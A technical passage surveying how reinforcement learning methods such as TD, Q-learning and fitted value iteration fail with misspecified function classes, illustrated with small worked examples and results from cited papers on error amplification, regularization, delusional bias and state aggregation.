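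TD can fail even when the class is nearly right and the data cover every state well, as they do in both examples. Kolter's policy visits state 2 at most 1.75 times as often as it appears in the data. In the sign-flip example, a program that starts in state 1 makes 90% of its discounted visits to state 2, which makes up 67% of the data, so the concentrability coefficient is only 1.34.

### Why the error grows

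Scherrer explains the factor geometrically. Ordinary regression projects the true values perpendicularly onto the class, while TD projects them at an oblique angle set by the data and the transitions. In the sign-flip example, the TD equation requires the errors e₁ and e₂ in the two states to satisfy 0.33e₁ − 0.163e₂ = 0, so TD moves from the true point (1, 2.05) along a line of slope 2.02. The class is a line of slope 2. The two lines are within 0.3 degrees of parallel, so they meet far from the true point, at (−1.04, −2.08). If the true point lies on the class, the angle makes no difference, so a realizable example cannot reveal the problem.

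One remedy is to change the objective. Bellman residual minimization picks the function with the smallest mean-square gap to its own backup, without projecting the backup first. In the example it gives w ≈ 1.05. Scherrer shows that the value error is at most a constant times the residual, where the constant depends on the transitions and the data, and that TD has no such guarantee. But on a three-state problem from Sutton and colleagues, TD finds the best function in the class and residual minimization does not. In Scherrer's simulations, TD usually did slightly better than residual minimization, but sometimes did so badly that it was worse on average.

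Longer backups also change the angle. With two-step targets, the example settles at w = 0.998. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* bounds the largest error of the n-step fixed point by 1/(1 − γⁿ‖Π‖∞) times the largest error of the projection ΠV, provided the denominator is positive. Here ‖Π‖∞ is the largest factor by which the projection can increase a function's maximum absolute value. It is 1.11 in the example, so the multiplier in the bound falls from about 750 for one step to about 10 for two.

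Kolter's remedy restricts the data distribution. He requires that a transition followed by the projection never enlarge a function in the class, and proves that TD's error is then at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error achievable in the class. The number κ measures how far the data depart from the policy's own distribution and equals 1 when they agree. His algorithm reweights the samples, changing the weights as little as possible, until an estimate of this condition holds. In his chain, the condition allows p up to about 0.51, which excludes the blow-up. But the condition can be very strict. On the w and 2w chain, it fails for every p above zero, including p = 0.1, where TD does well.

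### Why regularization can fail

The standard remedy for unstable estimates is ℓ₂ regularization, which adds a penalty of η times the squared length of the weights. In ordinary regression, a larger penalty always shrinks the weights. In TD, the penalty changes the solution from b/A to b/(A + η), where b is computed from the rewards. With several features, A is a matrix and η is added along its diagonal. *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (Manek and Kolter, 2022) shows that regularization can fail in two ways, both of which occur in the two-state chain.

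At p = 0.33 and δ = 0.05, the regularized solution is w = −0.00415/(0.004 + η). This is negative for every η, while the true values are positive, so no amount of regularization does better than estimating zero for every state. Manek and Kolter call such a solution vacuous. Their own example has three states with true values of 1, 2.2 and 1.05, γ = 0.99, and two features that represent these values almost perfectly. They find a data distribution under which TD's error is at least as large as the error from guessing zero, whatever the penalty.

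Regularization can also ruin a good solution. At p = 0.5, A is −0.2, so TD diverges, but the fixed point still exists at w = 1.09. A gradient-TD method would find it, as would least-squares TD (LSTD), which solves the TD equation directly rather than iteratively. With a penalty η, the solution becomes w = 0.2175/(0.2 − η), which doubles to 2.2 at η = 0.1 and has no finite value at η = 0.2. Larger penalties make TD stable, but w is then negative and the answer is again worse than w = 0. In the three-state example, with the data split 5%, 5% and 90% among the states, the error blows up near η = 0.063.

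A common safeguard is to choose η large enough to make the regularized equation stable. Manek and Kolter show that this can turn a useful solution into a vacuous one, as it does here. They also show that a penalty suited to one data distribution can be useless for another, which matters when the data change during training while η stays fixed. They also tested an error bound that relies on regularization and a target network. The bound holds in their example but permits an error about 2,000 times that of guessing zero.

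Emphatic TD instead addresses the cause by reweighting the data to look on-policy. The program usually has to learn those weights too, and regularizing them can bring the problem back. Manek and Kolter give an example in which the policy visits the three states 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, but the data are split 20%, 20% and 60%. The method they study, COF-PAC, finds accurate values without regularization, but its error is unbounded when the penalty on the learned weights is near 0.0002. They consider regularization reasonable if someone checks for these failures, and advise testing penalties across several orders of magnitude.

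### The best factor any method can reach

TD's approximation factor might be large because of the algorithm or because the data contain too little information. To separate these causes, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, give the learner infinite data. The learner estimates the values of one policy, and the approximation factor is its error divided by the error of the best linear function. The best possible factor depends on whether the error is averaged over the data or is the largest over all states, whether the data include every state, and whether the learner can tell states apart. A learner given only the states' features can't distinguish two states with the same features, a problem known as state aliasing.

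| What the learner has | Average error, weighted by the data | Largest error over states |
|---|---|---|
| Some states may be missing from the data, with or without aliasing | about √(1 + (γk/σ)²) | about 1 + (1 + γ)/σ′ |
| Every state in the data, with aliasing | about √(1 + (γk/σ)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
| Every state in the data, no aliasing | 1 | 1 |

The number k is the largest factor by which a transition followed by the projection can enlarge a function, measured over the data. It can be infinite when transitions lead to states missing from the data. Both σ and σ′ measure how far the TD equation is from singular. σ′ is the smallest singular value of the matrix A, and σ is the smallest singular value after the features are rescaled to unit covariance. "About" means that the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant when the factors are large. The lower bounds are worst cases over problems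 with the same k and σ, so they do not rule out better results on a particular problem. The paper's summary table lists 1/(2(1 − γ)) for the aliased case with full coverage, but its theorems give 2/(1 − γ).

LSTD achieves the factors in the first row and the average-error factor in the second. In those settings, a nearly singular TD equation therefore marks a class of problems on which every method can fail, not only TD. The sign-flip example belongs in the last row if the program can observe which state it is in, because the data contain both states. A program could then estimate the chain in a table, solve it, and project the result to get w = 1.02, so the factor of 264 is entirely due to TD. The table approach needs a sample size that grows with the number of states.

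The factor 2/(1 − γ) comes from two problems that produce identical data for a learner that observes only features. Both have two states with the same feature, so the class contains only constants, and state 1 supplies 99% of the data. In the first problem, both states lead to state 2, and the reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the true values are 1 and 0. In the second, either state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, so both values are 9.9 at γ = 0.9. The learner gets a reward of 1 in 99% of transitions in both problems, so it must give the same answer in both. That answer has to be 9.9, because the class is exactly right in the second problem and any other answer there would make the factor infinite. In the first problem, 9.9 is off by 9.9 in state 2, while the constant 0.5 is off by 0.5 in both states. The ratio of these errors is 19.8. As state 1's share of the data approaches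 100%, the ratio approaches 20. In the data-weighted norm, it starts at about 90 and grows without limit.

### Ordinary regression and the density ratio

Even regression without bootstrapping can magnify a small error when the program applies the fitted function to a different distribution of states from the one in the data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study this case in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the class contains a function within ε of the target at every point, and that no point is more than C times as frequent in use as in the data. Even with infinite data, the function that least squares picks can then have a mean squared error in use of almost Cε², while another function in the class has at most ε².

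Take ε = 0.05, C = 100, and a class of two functions. The first is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. The second is exact on 99% of the data and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 1%, so its mean squared error is just under 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Least squares therefore picks the second function. If the program later makes predictions only in that 1% region, they will be off by nearly 0.5 instead of 0.05.

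Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares functions in pairs, and only on the points where the two differ by at least a threshold τ. It chooses the f in F that minimizes the following quantity, where the maximum runs over all g in F:

max over g of the data average of 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ} · [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²].

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. With τ = 3ε = 0.15, the comparison ignores the 99% of the data where the two functions differ by only 0.05, so the uneven function's small advantage there doesn't count. The even function is clearly better on the other 1%, so the method selects it.

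The general guarantee is that the mean squared error in use is at most 17ε² plus a term proportional to C·log|F|/n, where n is the number of samples. The analysis separately controls the method's error wherever it exceeds 4ε, which leaves 16ε² + ε², giving the factor of 17. The density ratio C now affects only the second term, which goes to zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that the class is finite, that its functions and the labels lie between −1 and 1, and that the class is close to the target at every point. It needs no information about where the predictions will be used. If the class is close only on average over the data, no method that returns a member of the class can avoid the factor C.

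The method improves on the worst case for least squares only when C exceeds 17. A variant lowers the constant to 10 but learns more slowly from data, and the best possible constant remains an open question. Computation is a larger obstacle, because the filter makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and the method does not appear tractable as it stands.

In offline reinforcement learning, adding the same filter to a method that fits Bellman backups reduces the loss from misspecification from order ε√C/(1 − γ) to order ε/(1 − γ). Here C is the concentrability coefficient over all greedy policies from the class. The result assumes that every backup of a function in F lies within ε of F at every state-action pair. The w and 2w class violates this assumption by a wide margin, so the theorem does not cover the sign-flip example. In that example C is only 1.34 while TD's factor is 264, so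 the density ratio does not explain the magnification.

Later work avoids the amplification by making extra assumptions. Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, assume that Q* is within ε of a linear function with only a few nonzero weights. Their algorithm eliminates candidate functions and finds a policy within order Hε of optimal, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of features and in H, the number of steps in an episode. They also show that the standard approach based on Bellman backups gives a weaker guarantee on this problem. For plain regression, *TILT* (2026) replaces density ratios with a penalty on the target distribution, which requires some knowledge of where the predictions will be used. In experiments with a deliberately misspecified class, it remained the most stable of the methods compared as the distribution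 shift grew, while weighting by the exact density ratio deteriorated rapidly.

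## Why can Q-learning settle on a bad policy when the class contains a better one?

A policy is expressible if it is the greedy policy of some function in F. Q-learning can settle on a poor policy even when a much better one is expressible, because it adjusts the weights to fit its targets, and a closer fit does not always produce a better greedy policy.

### Delusional bias

*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) traces delusional bias to Q-learning's backups, each of which maximizes separately over the actions in the next state. This is harmless with a full table, because one policy can combine any action in one state with any action in another, but a restricted class may rule out some combinations. *PC-PG* cites this bias as the reason to expect trouble in the binary-tree example.

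Their simplest example has four states, two actions, no discounting and two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Episodes start in s₁.

| State | Action a₁ | Features of a₁ | Action a₂ | Features of a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | pays 0.3, then leads to s₄ with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends | (0, 1) | leads to s₂ | (0.8, 0) |
| s₂ | ends | (0, 0) | leads to s₃ | (0.8, 0) |
| s₃ | ends | (0, 0) | leads to s₄ | (−1, 0) |
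| s₄ | ends | (0, 1) | pays 2 and ends | (−1, 0) |

The best policy takes a₂ everywhere and earns 2. No function in the class has this as its greedy policy, because a₂ has a higher value than a₁ at s₂ only if θ₁ is positive, and at s₃ only if θ₁ is negative. The best policy the class can express, which the weights (−2, 0.5) produce, takes a₁ at s₁ and a₂ at s₄ and earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

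If the training data contain each action half the time, Q-learning instead converges to about (−0.235, 0.279). At s₄ the estimate is then 0.279 for a₁ and 0.235 for a₂, so the greedy policy ends the episode there without collecting the 2, and earns only 0.3. Four updates hold θ₁ in place. The push from each one is the number of visits per episode, times the feature, times the gap between target and estimate:

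| Pair | Visits per episode | Estimate | Target | Push on θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₂ | 0.5 | −0.188 | 0 | +0.075 |
| s₂, a₂ | 0.25 | −0.188 | 0.235 | +0.085 |
| s₃, a₂ | 0.125 | 0.235 | 0.279 | −0.005 |
| s₄, a₂ | 0.0875 | 0.235 | 2 | −0.154 |

The reward of 2 pulls θ₁ down towards −2, and the update at s₂ pulls it back up. That update's target of 0.235 is calculated for a program that takes a₂ at s₃, which requires a negative θ₁. But moving the estimate at s₂ towards the target makes θ₁ less negative, which lowers the value at s₃ used to calculate the target. Without this update, Q-learning would settle at about (−0.43, 0.29), where the greedy policy is the best one the class can express. The class is the same with or without the update, so its limited accuracy alone does not explain the loss.

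The result also depends on how the program collects data. If it takes the greedy action 75% of the time, the bad resting point remains, but a second resting point appears near (−0.54, 0.34), and its greedy policy earns 0.5.

Some training orders do more damage. Suppose the program fully fits the transitions from s₄, then those from s₃, s₂ and s₁ in turn. After the first two fits, θ₁ is −2 and the estimate for a₂ at s₃ is 2. The next fit uses that 2 as the target at s₂ and sets θ₁ to 2.5. The target at s₁ is then also 2, and so is the estimate for taking a₂ there. But the estimate for a₂ at s₃ is now −2.5, so the greedy policy stops at s₃ and earns nothing.

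Lu and colleagues also construct problems in which delusional bias makes Q-learning diverge or cycle. In another of their problems, training with γ = 1 produces a worse policy than training with γ = 0, even when both policies are evaluated with γ = 1. Switching to a richer class of finite capacity doesn't remove the bias in general, because a large enough problem always has some combination of actions that the class can't express. Double Q-learning, a common modification, corrects the tendency of the maximum of several noisy estimates to be too high. This is a different error from delusional bias, which can occur without noise.

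### Backing up only consistent choices

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose storing several values for each state-action pair, each with the set of weights for which it is valid, called an information set. A backup then covers every action at the next state instead of taking a maximum. It pairs each action with the weights that make it greedy and drops any combination that no weights satisfy. Finally, the algorithm picks the information set with the highest value in the start state and returns weights from it.

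On the four-state example, working backwards and ignoring ties, this gives:

- s₄ is worth 2 if −θ₁ > θ₂, and 0 otherwise.
- s₃ is worth as much as s₄ if θ₁ is negative, and 0 otherwise.
- s₂ is worth 0 for all weights. Taking a₂ there requires a positive θ₁, and s₃ is then worth 0.
- At s₁, a₂ is worth 0, while a₁ is worth 0.5 if −θ₁ > θ₂ and 0.3 otherwise.

The program therefore chooses weights with −θ₁ > θ₂ > 0.8θ₁, such as (−2, 0.5), and earns 0.5.

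Lu and colleagues prove that two versions of this method find the best expressible policy and its true value. Policy-class value iteration requires a known MDP, while policy-class Q-learning learns from samples under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration. Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions, with values stored separately for each state-action pair, so the function class restricts the policies but does not generalize between states. They also assume a procedure that can check whether any function in F makes a given set of actions greedy. For linear classes this means solving a system of linear inequalities, but for neural networks the problem is NP-hard.

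The number of information sets is polynomial in the number of states, but the exponent grows with the capacity of the class. For n states, m actions and d features, the bound on the time for one round of value iteration contains the factor (n·m(m−1)/2)^(2d). With 1,000 states, two actions and ten features, this factor is 10^60. The actual number of information sets can be far smaller. For example, a version of policy-class Q-learning with linear regression needed eight on the four-state example.

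They also tested the method on small grid worlds with random features, using four features for a 4 × 4 grid and five for a 5 × 5 grid. Ordinary value iteration and Q-learning produced policies with zero value in 9 of 10 trials on the smaller grid and all 10 on the larger one. Policy-class value iteration came close to the best possible policy.

*ConQUR* makes the idea practical for deep Q-networks by replacing exact consistency with a penalty. If a target was computed using action a at the next state s′, the loss includes λ times the sum, over the other actions a′, of max(0, Q(s′,a′) − Q(s′,a)). The penalty is zero while a is still greedy. With λ = 0.5, the penalty alone improved deep Q-networks in 11 of 19 Atari games. With the best λ for each game, it helped in 16, but choosing λ after seeing the scores favors the method.

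The full method also keeps up to 16 candidate networks with different assumptions about future actions. The experimenters took trained deep Q-networks for 59 games and retrained only the last layer, so that better features could not explain any gain. Scores rose by 189% on average, but much of this came from a few games, including Venture, where the score rose to 35 times its old value. A fairer comparison gives ordinary Q-learning the same extra training and the same number of candidates. Against that baseline, the full method gained at least 10% in 16 games and between 1% and 10% in 19, made little difference in 16, and lost more than 1% in 8. So delusional bias probably reduces deep Q-networks' reward in these games, but usually not by much. Even this comparison can't fully separate the effect of removing delusional bias from other effects of the penalty, which is also a form of regularization.

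### The worst policy from any start

In Young and Sutton's example, a program permanently takes the worse of two routes. This shows that delusional bias is only part of the explanation. Their algorithm, approximate policy iteration, fits the true values of the current policy, weighting each state by how often that policy visits it.

As before, the left route (through B and D) earns 0 and the right route (through C and E) earns 2, while B and E share one number and C and D another. If the current policy goes right with probability ρ, it visits E with probability ρ and B with probability 1 − ρ, so their shared number becomes ρ·V(E) + (1 − ρ)·V(B). The number for C and D is a similar average. Young and Sutton obtain three different behaviors just by moving the rewards along the routes:

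| True values of B and D | True values of C and E | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ | alternates between left and right forever |
| 0 and −1 | 2 and −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 | stays left if ρ starts at 1/4 or less, otherwise right |
| 0 and −1 | 2 and 3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 | goes left from every start |

In the last row, the estimate for B is 1 higher than the estimate for C, whatever ρ is. One round therefore moves any starting policy to the left route, where it stays.

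The program goes right under any function that gives C a higher value than B. But the only function in the class with the correct values along the right-hand route, and so with zero on-policy evaluation error there, ranks left above right, so the program goes left when it uses that function.

The class can express both routes, and only the choice at the start matters, so the failure does not come from a combination of actions that the class cannot express. This algorithm does not bootstrap, and adding bootstrapping does not help. Young and Sutton prove that approximate value iteration, which fits bootstrapped targets, has the same resting points whenever the class is linear and contains, for each deterministic policy, exactly one function that matches the policy's values on the states it visits.

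In their experiments, Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value function together, converged to the worse route in the last example. Q-learning first moved towards the better route, but its performance then dropped sharply as its estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting. A deep Q-network with only two hidden units also usually learned values that favored the worse route, though 7 of its 30 runs kept switching between the routes. With four hidden units, it learned the better route, but slowly.

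REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, avoids this problem because it follows an estimate of the gradient of expected reward instead of ranking actions by fitted values. The best policy the class can express is always a stationary point for REINFORCE, but the method can also stop at a local optimum, and its estimates are noisier than Q-learning's.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, describe how Q-learning and SARSA can both oscillate or reach different policies on different runs, possibly including the worst one. SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that replaces the maximum in the target with the estimate for the next action the program actually takes. Both methods are hard to analyze because the greedy policy changes abruptly when two estimates cross. Gopalan and Thoppe therefore model learning with a differential inclusion, which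 allows several directions of change at such a point, where an ordinary differential equation allows only one.

### A better fit with a worse ranking

A learner can start with the optimal policy, collect all its data from that policy, and still end up with a worse one. Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, show this with two states, A and B. In either state, one action leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, and the other action reverses these probabilities. Only a transition from B to B gives a reward, which is 1. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy always chooses the action more likely to lead to B, and the true values under this policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

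The class has one weight and gives A the value 2w and B the value w. It ranks B above A only when w is negative. The optimal policy spends 20% of its time in A and 80% in B, so the best least-squares fit is

w = (0.2 × 2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1.44) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 0.88.

The estimates are then 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B, which is the wrong order. Weaver and Baxter used TD(λ), a family of methods that runs from one-step TD at λ = 0 to Monte Carlo regression at λ = 1. TD(λ) moved w from −10, which ranks the states correctly but has very large errors, to 0.88. At λ = 1 there is no bootstrapping, so the wrong order comes from the least-squares objective itself.

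They found a similar effect in backgammon. To keep the policy fixed, they trained a copy of a network while the original kept playing. The copy's win rate against a standard opponent fell from 0.46 to 0.30. The estimated error in its values rose at first, then halved while its play continued to get worse.

Their alternative, STD(λ), trains on the difference between two states that the program could reach next. In the two-state example, the features differ by 1 and the true values by −0.8, so fitting the difference directly gives w = −0.8 and ranks the states correctly. They prove that STD(λ) never makes the policy worse in this two-state system. As they present it, the method applies to problems with at most two possible next states.

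### When does linear Q-learning converge?

A single-state problem shows why convergence is hard to guarantee. It has two actions, both of which lead back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. Action 1 has reward −0.8 and action 2 has reward 0.2, so Q* is 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. The function class estimates these values as θ and 2θ, so it contains Q* at θ = 1.

If the data contain both actions equally often, the average update is proportional to

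- 0.2θ − 0.2 when θ is positive,
- −1.15θ − 0.2 when θ is negative.

Above θ = 1 the first expression is positive, so θ grows without limit. From any start below 1, θ settles at about −0.17, where action 1 has the higher estimate. The program then takes action 1 forever, which is worth −8, although the optimal policy is worth 2. If the program instead collects its own data, acting greedily except for a random action 10% of the time, θ no longer diverges but has two stable resting points. Positive starts lead to θ = 1 and the best policy, while negative starts lead to θ ≈ −3.6 and the worst policy.

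For data from a fixed policy, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give a condition under which linear Q-learning converges with probability 1 to a function that equals the projection of its own backup. They have since corrected the condition, which now requires, for some η > 0,

E[f(s,a)²] ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² · E[f(s,a_g)²]

for every f and g in F. Here a is the action in the data and a_g is the greedy action for g. The theorem also assumes that the data policy tries every action, that its Markov chain settles quickly into one stationary distribution, that the features are linearly independent, and that the step sizes meet the usual conditions.

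In the one-state problem, the inequality becomes 2.5 ≥ 8(1 + η)γ², which fails for γ above 0.56. If all actions have features of the same length, the inequality requires γ below 1/√2, or about 0.71. Melo and colleagues say it will seldom hold in practice. The inequality is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so Q-learning may still converge when the inequality doesn't hold.

They also prove that SARSA converges with finitely many states if every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy changes gradually enough as the weights change. The second condition rules out a nearly greedy policy, which can switch actions after a tiny change in the weights. The theorem therefore applies most easily to policies that respond little to what the program has learned, and it doesn't establish how good the final policy is.

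Boundedness is easier to guarantee than convergence. Liu and colleagues showed that the weights w of linear Q-learning stay bounded if the program acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks each action with probability proportional to exp(κQ(s,a)), where κ = κ₀/max(1, ‖w‖). Because κ is divided by the size of the weights, doubling all the weights doesn't change the policy once they are large. With suitable κ₀ and ε, the program then usually takes the action that maximizes Q in the update, so Q-learning behaves much like on-policy TD, which is stable. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that other randomized policies with the same scaling would also work.

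Mehta and Meyn (2026) show in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that, under a similar policy, the weights stay bounded and the projected equation has at least one solution. With a single weight, Q-learning converges to one of finitely many solutions, but with two weights it may cycle, and with more its behavior can be even more complicated.

Their main counterexample has two states, two actions, γ = 0.75 and a two-weight function class that represents Q* exactly at weights (1, 0). With κ₀ = 20 and ε = 0.001, Q-learning has a second stable solution near (0.008, 0.994). The greedy policy at that solution takes the wrong action in the first state. Its total discounted cost from that state is 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy, as calculated from their transition probabilities and costs. Gradient descent on the mean-square Bellman error also has two stationary points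 on this problem.

Purely random data leave this example with a single stable solution, at Q*, but make Q* unstable in the one-state problem, so no one way of collecting data is safe for every problem. Mehta and Meyn suggest training several times, testing each policy and keeping the best. In 500 runs from one deliberately chosen starting point, roughly half ended near each solution. An offline learner can't test its policies by running them, so it would have to compare them using the same fixed data.

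### Very wrong values with good actions

Misspecification can also be harmless. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) begins with bandits, decision problems with a single state in which each action gives a reward. In its example, two actions have mean rewards of 20 and 18, and the function class estimates these as 3θ and θ. Even the best member of the class is off by 8.5 on both, more than four times the gap between the mean rewards.

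Even so, least squares always picks the right action. Fitting only the first action gives θ = 6.7, fitting only the second gives θ = 18, and fitting any mixture of the two gives a value in between. Since θ is positive, the first action always has the higher estimate. If the rewards were 3 and 20 instead, θ would lie between 1 and 20, and the program would choose the wrong action whatever the data.

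The general condition for a linear class with d weights works the same way. For any d actions with linearly independent features, one weight vector fits their true rewards exactly. Every weighted least-squares fit is an average of these exact fits, so if all of them rank the best action first, the least-squares fit does too, whatever the mixture of data. In Weaver and Baxter's example, the exact fits for the two states are w = 0.32 and w = 1.44. Both rank the states wrongly, so every least-squares fit does too, however the data is weighted.

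Banerjee and Gopalan prove that when the condition holds with some margin, the total reward that two standard bandit algorithms lose by not always taking the best action grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The algorithms are ε-greedy, which takes a random action in round t with probability 1/√t, and LinUCB, which favors actions whose rewards are still uncertain. The results extend to contextual bandits, where rewards depend on an observed situation but actions do not affect the next one. The published version, Banerjee and Gopalan (2026), presents results for bandits, while the result for MDPs comes from the 2024 version.

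That result covers FQI in episodes with a fixed number of steps H, finitely many states and actions, and data from a fixed policy. FQI works backwards from the last step. The result requires that whenever the weights for the next step make the optimal action greedy in every state, the regression for the current step produces weights that do the same, even if the data frequencies change by up to δ. FQI then finds the optimal policy with probability at least 1 − p, after a number of episodes of order log(S²AH/p)/δ² for S states and A actions. Neither realizability nor completeness is necessary. Checking the condition requires knowing the optimal action in every state, so a practitioner can use it to explain why FQI succeeded on a problem but not to predict that it will.

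The condition is also harder to meet when actions have later consequences. Banerjee and Gopalan's example of a robust class contains only functions at a fixed small distance from a constant. Fitting such a function to equally frequent actions preserves their order but shrinks the differences between them. This does no harm in a bandit. But suppose the first action in a two-step problem chooses between two states, where the two actions give rewards of 2 and 0 in the first state and 10 and 0 in the second. Reaching the second state is worth 8 more, but with a fixed distance of 1, the fitted values of the two states differ by only 0.97. If choosing the second state reduces the immediate reward by 0.5, FQI still chooses it correctly. If it reduces the immediate reward by 3, FQI chooses the first state and gets 5 less in total, even though it ranks the second-step actions correctly within each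 state.

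## What happens when the class is right on some states and wrong on others?

A function class can represent values exactly on the states a good policy visits and be badly wrong elsewhere. If the two regions share no features, regression on observed returns can confine the errors to the region where the class is wrong. Bootstrapping spreads the errors beyond that region, because it uses the estimate for each state in the target for the state before it. The errors eventually affect the decision whether to enter the region.

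### The safe branch and the tree

The binary-tree example from *PC-PG* has a safe action L, which is worth 1/2, and an action R, which leads into the tree. L, R and the state that follows L each have their own feature coordinate, and the features in the tree are zero in those three coordinates but otherwise arbitrary. Describing the whole problem as a linear MDP, even approximately, would need a number of features exponential in the tree's depth H.

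The paper makes two observations about methods that back up values. First, the backup at R is exact. R's feature affects no other estimate, so the learner can set R's value equal to its estimate for the tree without worsening the fit elsewhere, and the bad estimate reaches the start state unchanged. Second, nothing ensures that the errors in the tree are underestimates, which would do no harm.

These observations suggest that Q-learning may fail, but the paper proves no lower bound for it. For a fixed dataset, a tree of depth one is enough to produce the failure. Let γ = 1, as in all the small examples below, and let R lead to a state with two actions that each pay 0.3. The class estimates them as θ and 3θ. If 90% of the data at that state come from the first action, least squares gives

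θ = (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 0.2,

so the estimates are 0.2 and 0.6. Q-learning takes the larger one, values R at 0.6, and earns 0.3 instead of 0.5. A learner that gathers its own data would probably escape here. It would try the overrated second action more often, and once that action makes up 90% of the data, its estimate drops to 0.31 and L looks better again.

### Two states that share one value

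The failure can occur without a maximum over actions. Suppose action L gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while action R leads to state u with probability 0.9 and state v with probability 0.1. The episode then ends with a reward of 0 in u or 1 in v. The class has one weight for L, one for R, and one shared by u and v. It can represent the values of both first actions exactly (0.5 and 0.1), but any shared value is off by at least 0.5 in u or v.

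The dataset holds 1,000 episodes that began with R, of which 900 reached u and 100 reached v, another 3,500 that started in v, and some that began with L. State v supplies 3,600 of the 4,500 last steps, or 80%, so the shared value settles at 0.8. Both possible successors of R have this estimate, so R does too. Q-learning therefore takes R and earns 0.1 on average. TD also estimates 0.8 when it evaluates the policy that takes R. Monte Carlo regression fits R's weight to the returns that followed R, which average 0.1, so it takes L.

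The extra episodes cause the error. With only the 1,000 episodes from the start state, 10% of the last steps would come from v, and the bootstrapped value of R would be 0.1, which is correct. The learner picks the wrong action once more than 50% of the last steps come from v.

Bootstrapping can still fail when the data is balanced. In a second version, action A always leads to u, action B always leads to v, and a safe action gives a reward of 0.6. If half the data comes from u and half from v, their shared value is 0.5, and so are the bootstrapped values of A and B.

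| Example | Bootstrapped estimates | Choice and reward | Monte Carlo estimates | Choice and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R leads to u or v, 80% of last steps from v | L 0.5, R 0.8 | R, earns 0.1 | L 0.5, R 0.1 | L, earns 0.5 |
| A leads to u, B leads to v, balanced data | safe 0.6, A 0.5, B 0.5 | safe, earns 0.6 | safe 0.6, A 0, B 1 | B, earns 1 |

In the second version, no weighting of the data makes the learner reliably choose B. If v's share rises above 60%, the estimated values of A and B both exceed that of the safe action, but they are equal, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. The backup discards the difference between u and v before it reaches the start state, even though the class has separate weights at that state that could represent it.

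Monte Carlo regression gets both examples right because the weights for the first actions are used only for those actions. *PC-PG* points out that its result also needs this separation, since errors in the tree could otherwise spoil the fit on the good side. If R in the first example also shared the weight of u and v, Monte Carlo regression would average the returns from all 5,500 visits, value R at 3,700/5,500 ≈ 0.67, and take R too.

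### Weighting states by the policy's own visits

*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives a sharp bound for a counterpart of the first example. It studies classes that divide the states into groups and give each group one value. Averaging within groups never increases the largest error, so fitted value iteration always converges with these classes, unlike in the w and 2w chain. However, the fixed point can still produce a very bad policy.

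In a simplified form of his example, 200 states are split evenly into an odd group and an even group. State 1 costs nothing and leads back to itself. From state 2, the learner can move to state 1 for free or stay at a cost of 30 per step. The remaining odd states each cost 2 and lead to state 1, and the remaining even states each cost −2 and lead to state 2. The best policy moves from state 2 to state 1, so both states have a true cost of zero, which the class can represent exactly. The other states have true costs of 2 and −2, and the best member of the class is off by 1.

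With γ = 0.9 and equal weight on all states, the 99 ordinary members of each group outweigh states 1 and 2. The odd group's estimate settles at 19.8 and the even group's at −16.8. At state 2, the estimated cost of moving is then 0.9 × 19.8 = 17.8, while the estimated cost of staying is 30 − 0.9 × 16.8 = 14.9. The learner therefore stays and incurs a cost of 30 per step forever, even though moving would take it to a state with zero cost.

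Writing Δ for the smallest achievable error, Van Roy proves that the loss per step is at most 4γΔ/(1 − γ), which is 36 here, and that no smaller bound holds for equal weights. If the weights are instead the long-run visit frequencies of the resulting greedy policy, and every group receives some visits, the loss averaged over those visits is at most 2γΔ, or 1.8. In the example the policy spends nearly all its time in states 1 and 2, so both estimates go to about zero and the learner moves to state 1. (His version includes small random jumps, so that the policy does visit both groups.)

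The weights depend on the policy and the policy depends on the weights, so this result describes a fixed point but gives no procedure for finding it. Van Roy notes that the fixed point may not exist. Adding some random exploration can make one exist, but he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to converge to it on a broad class of problems.

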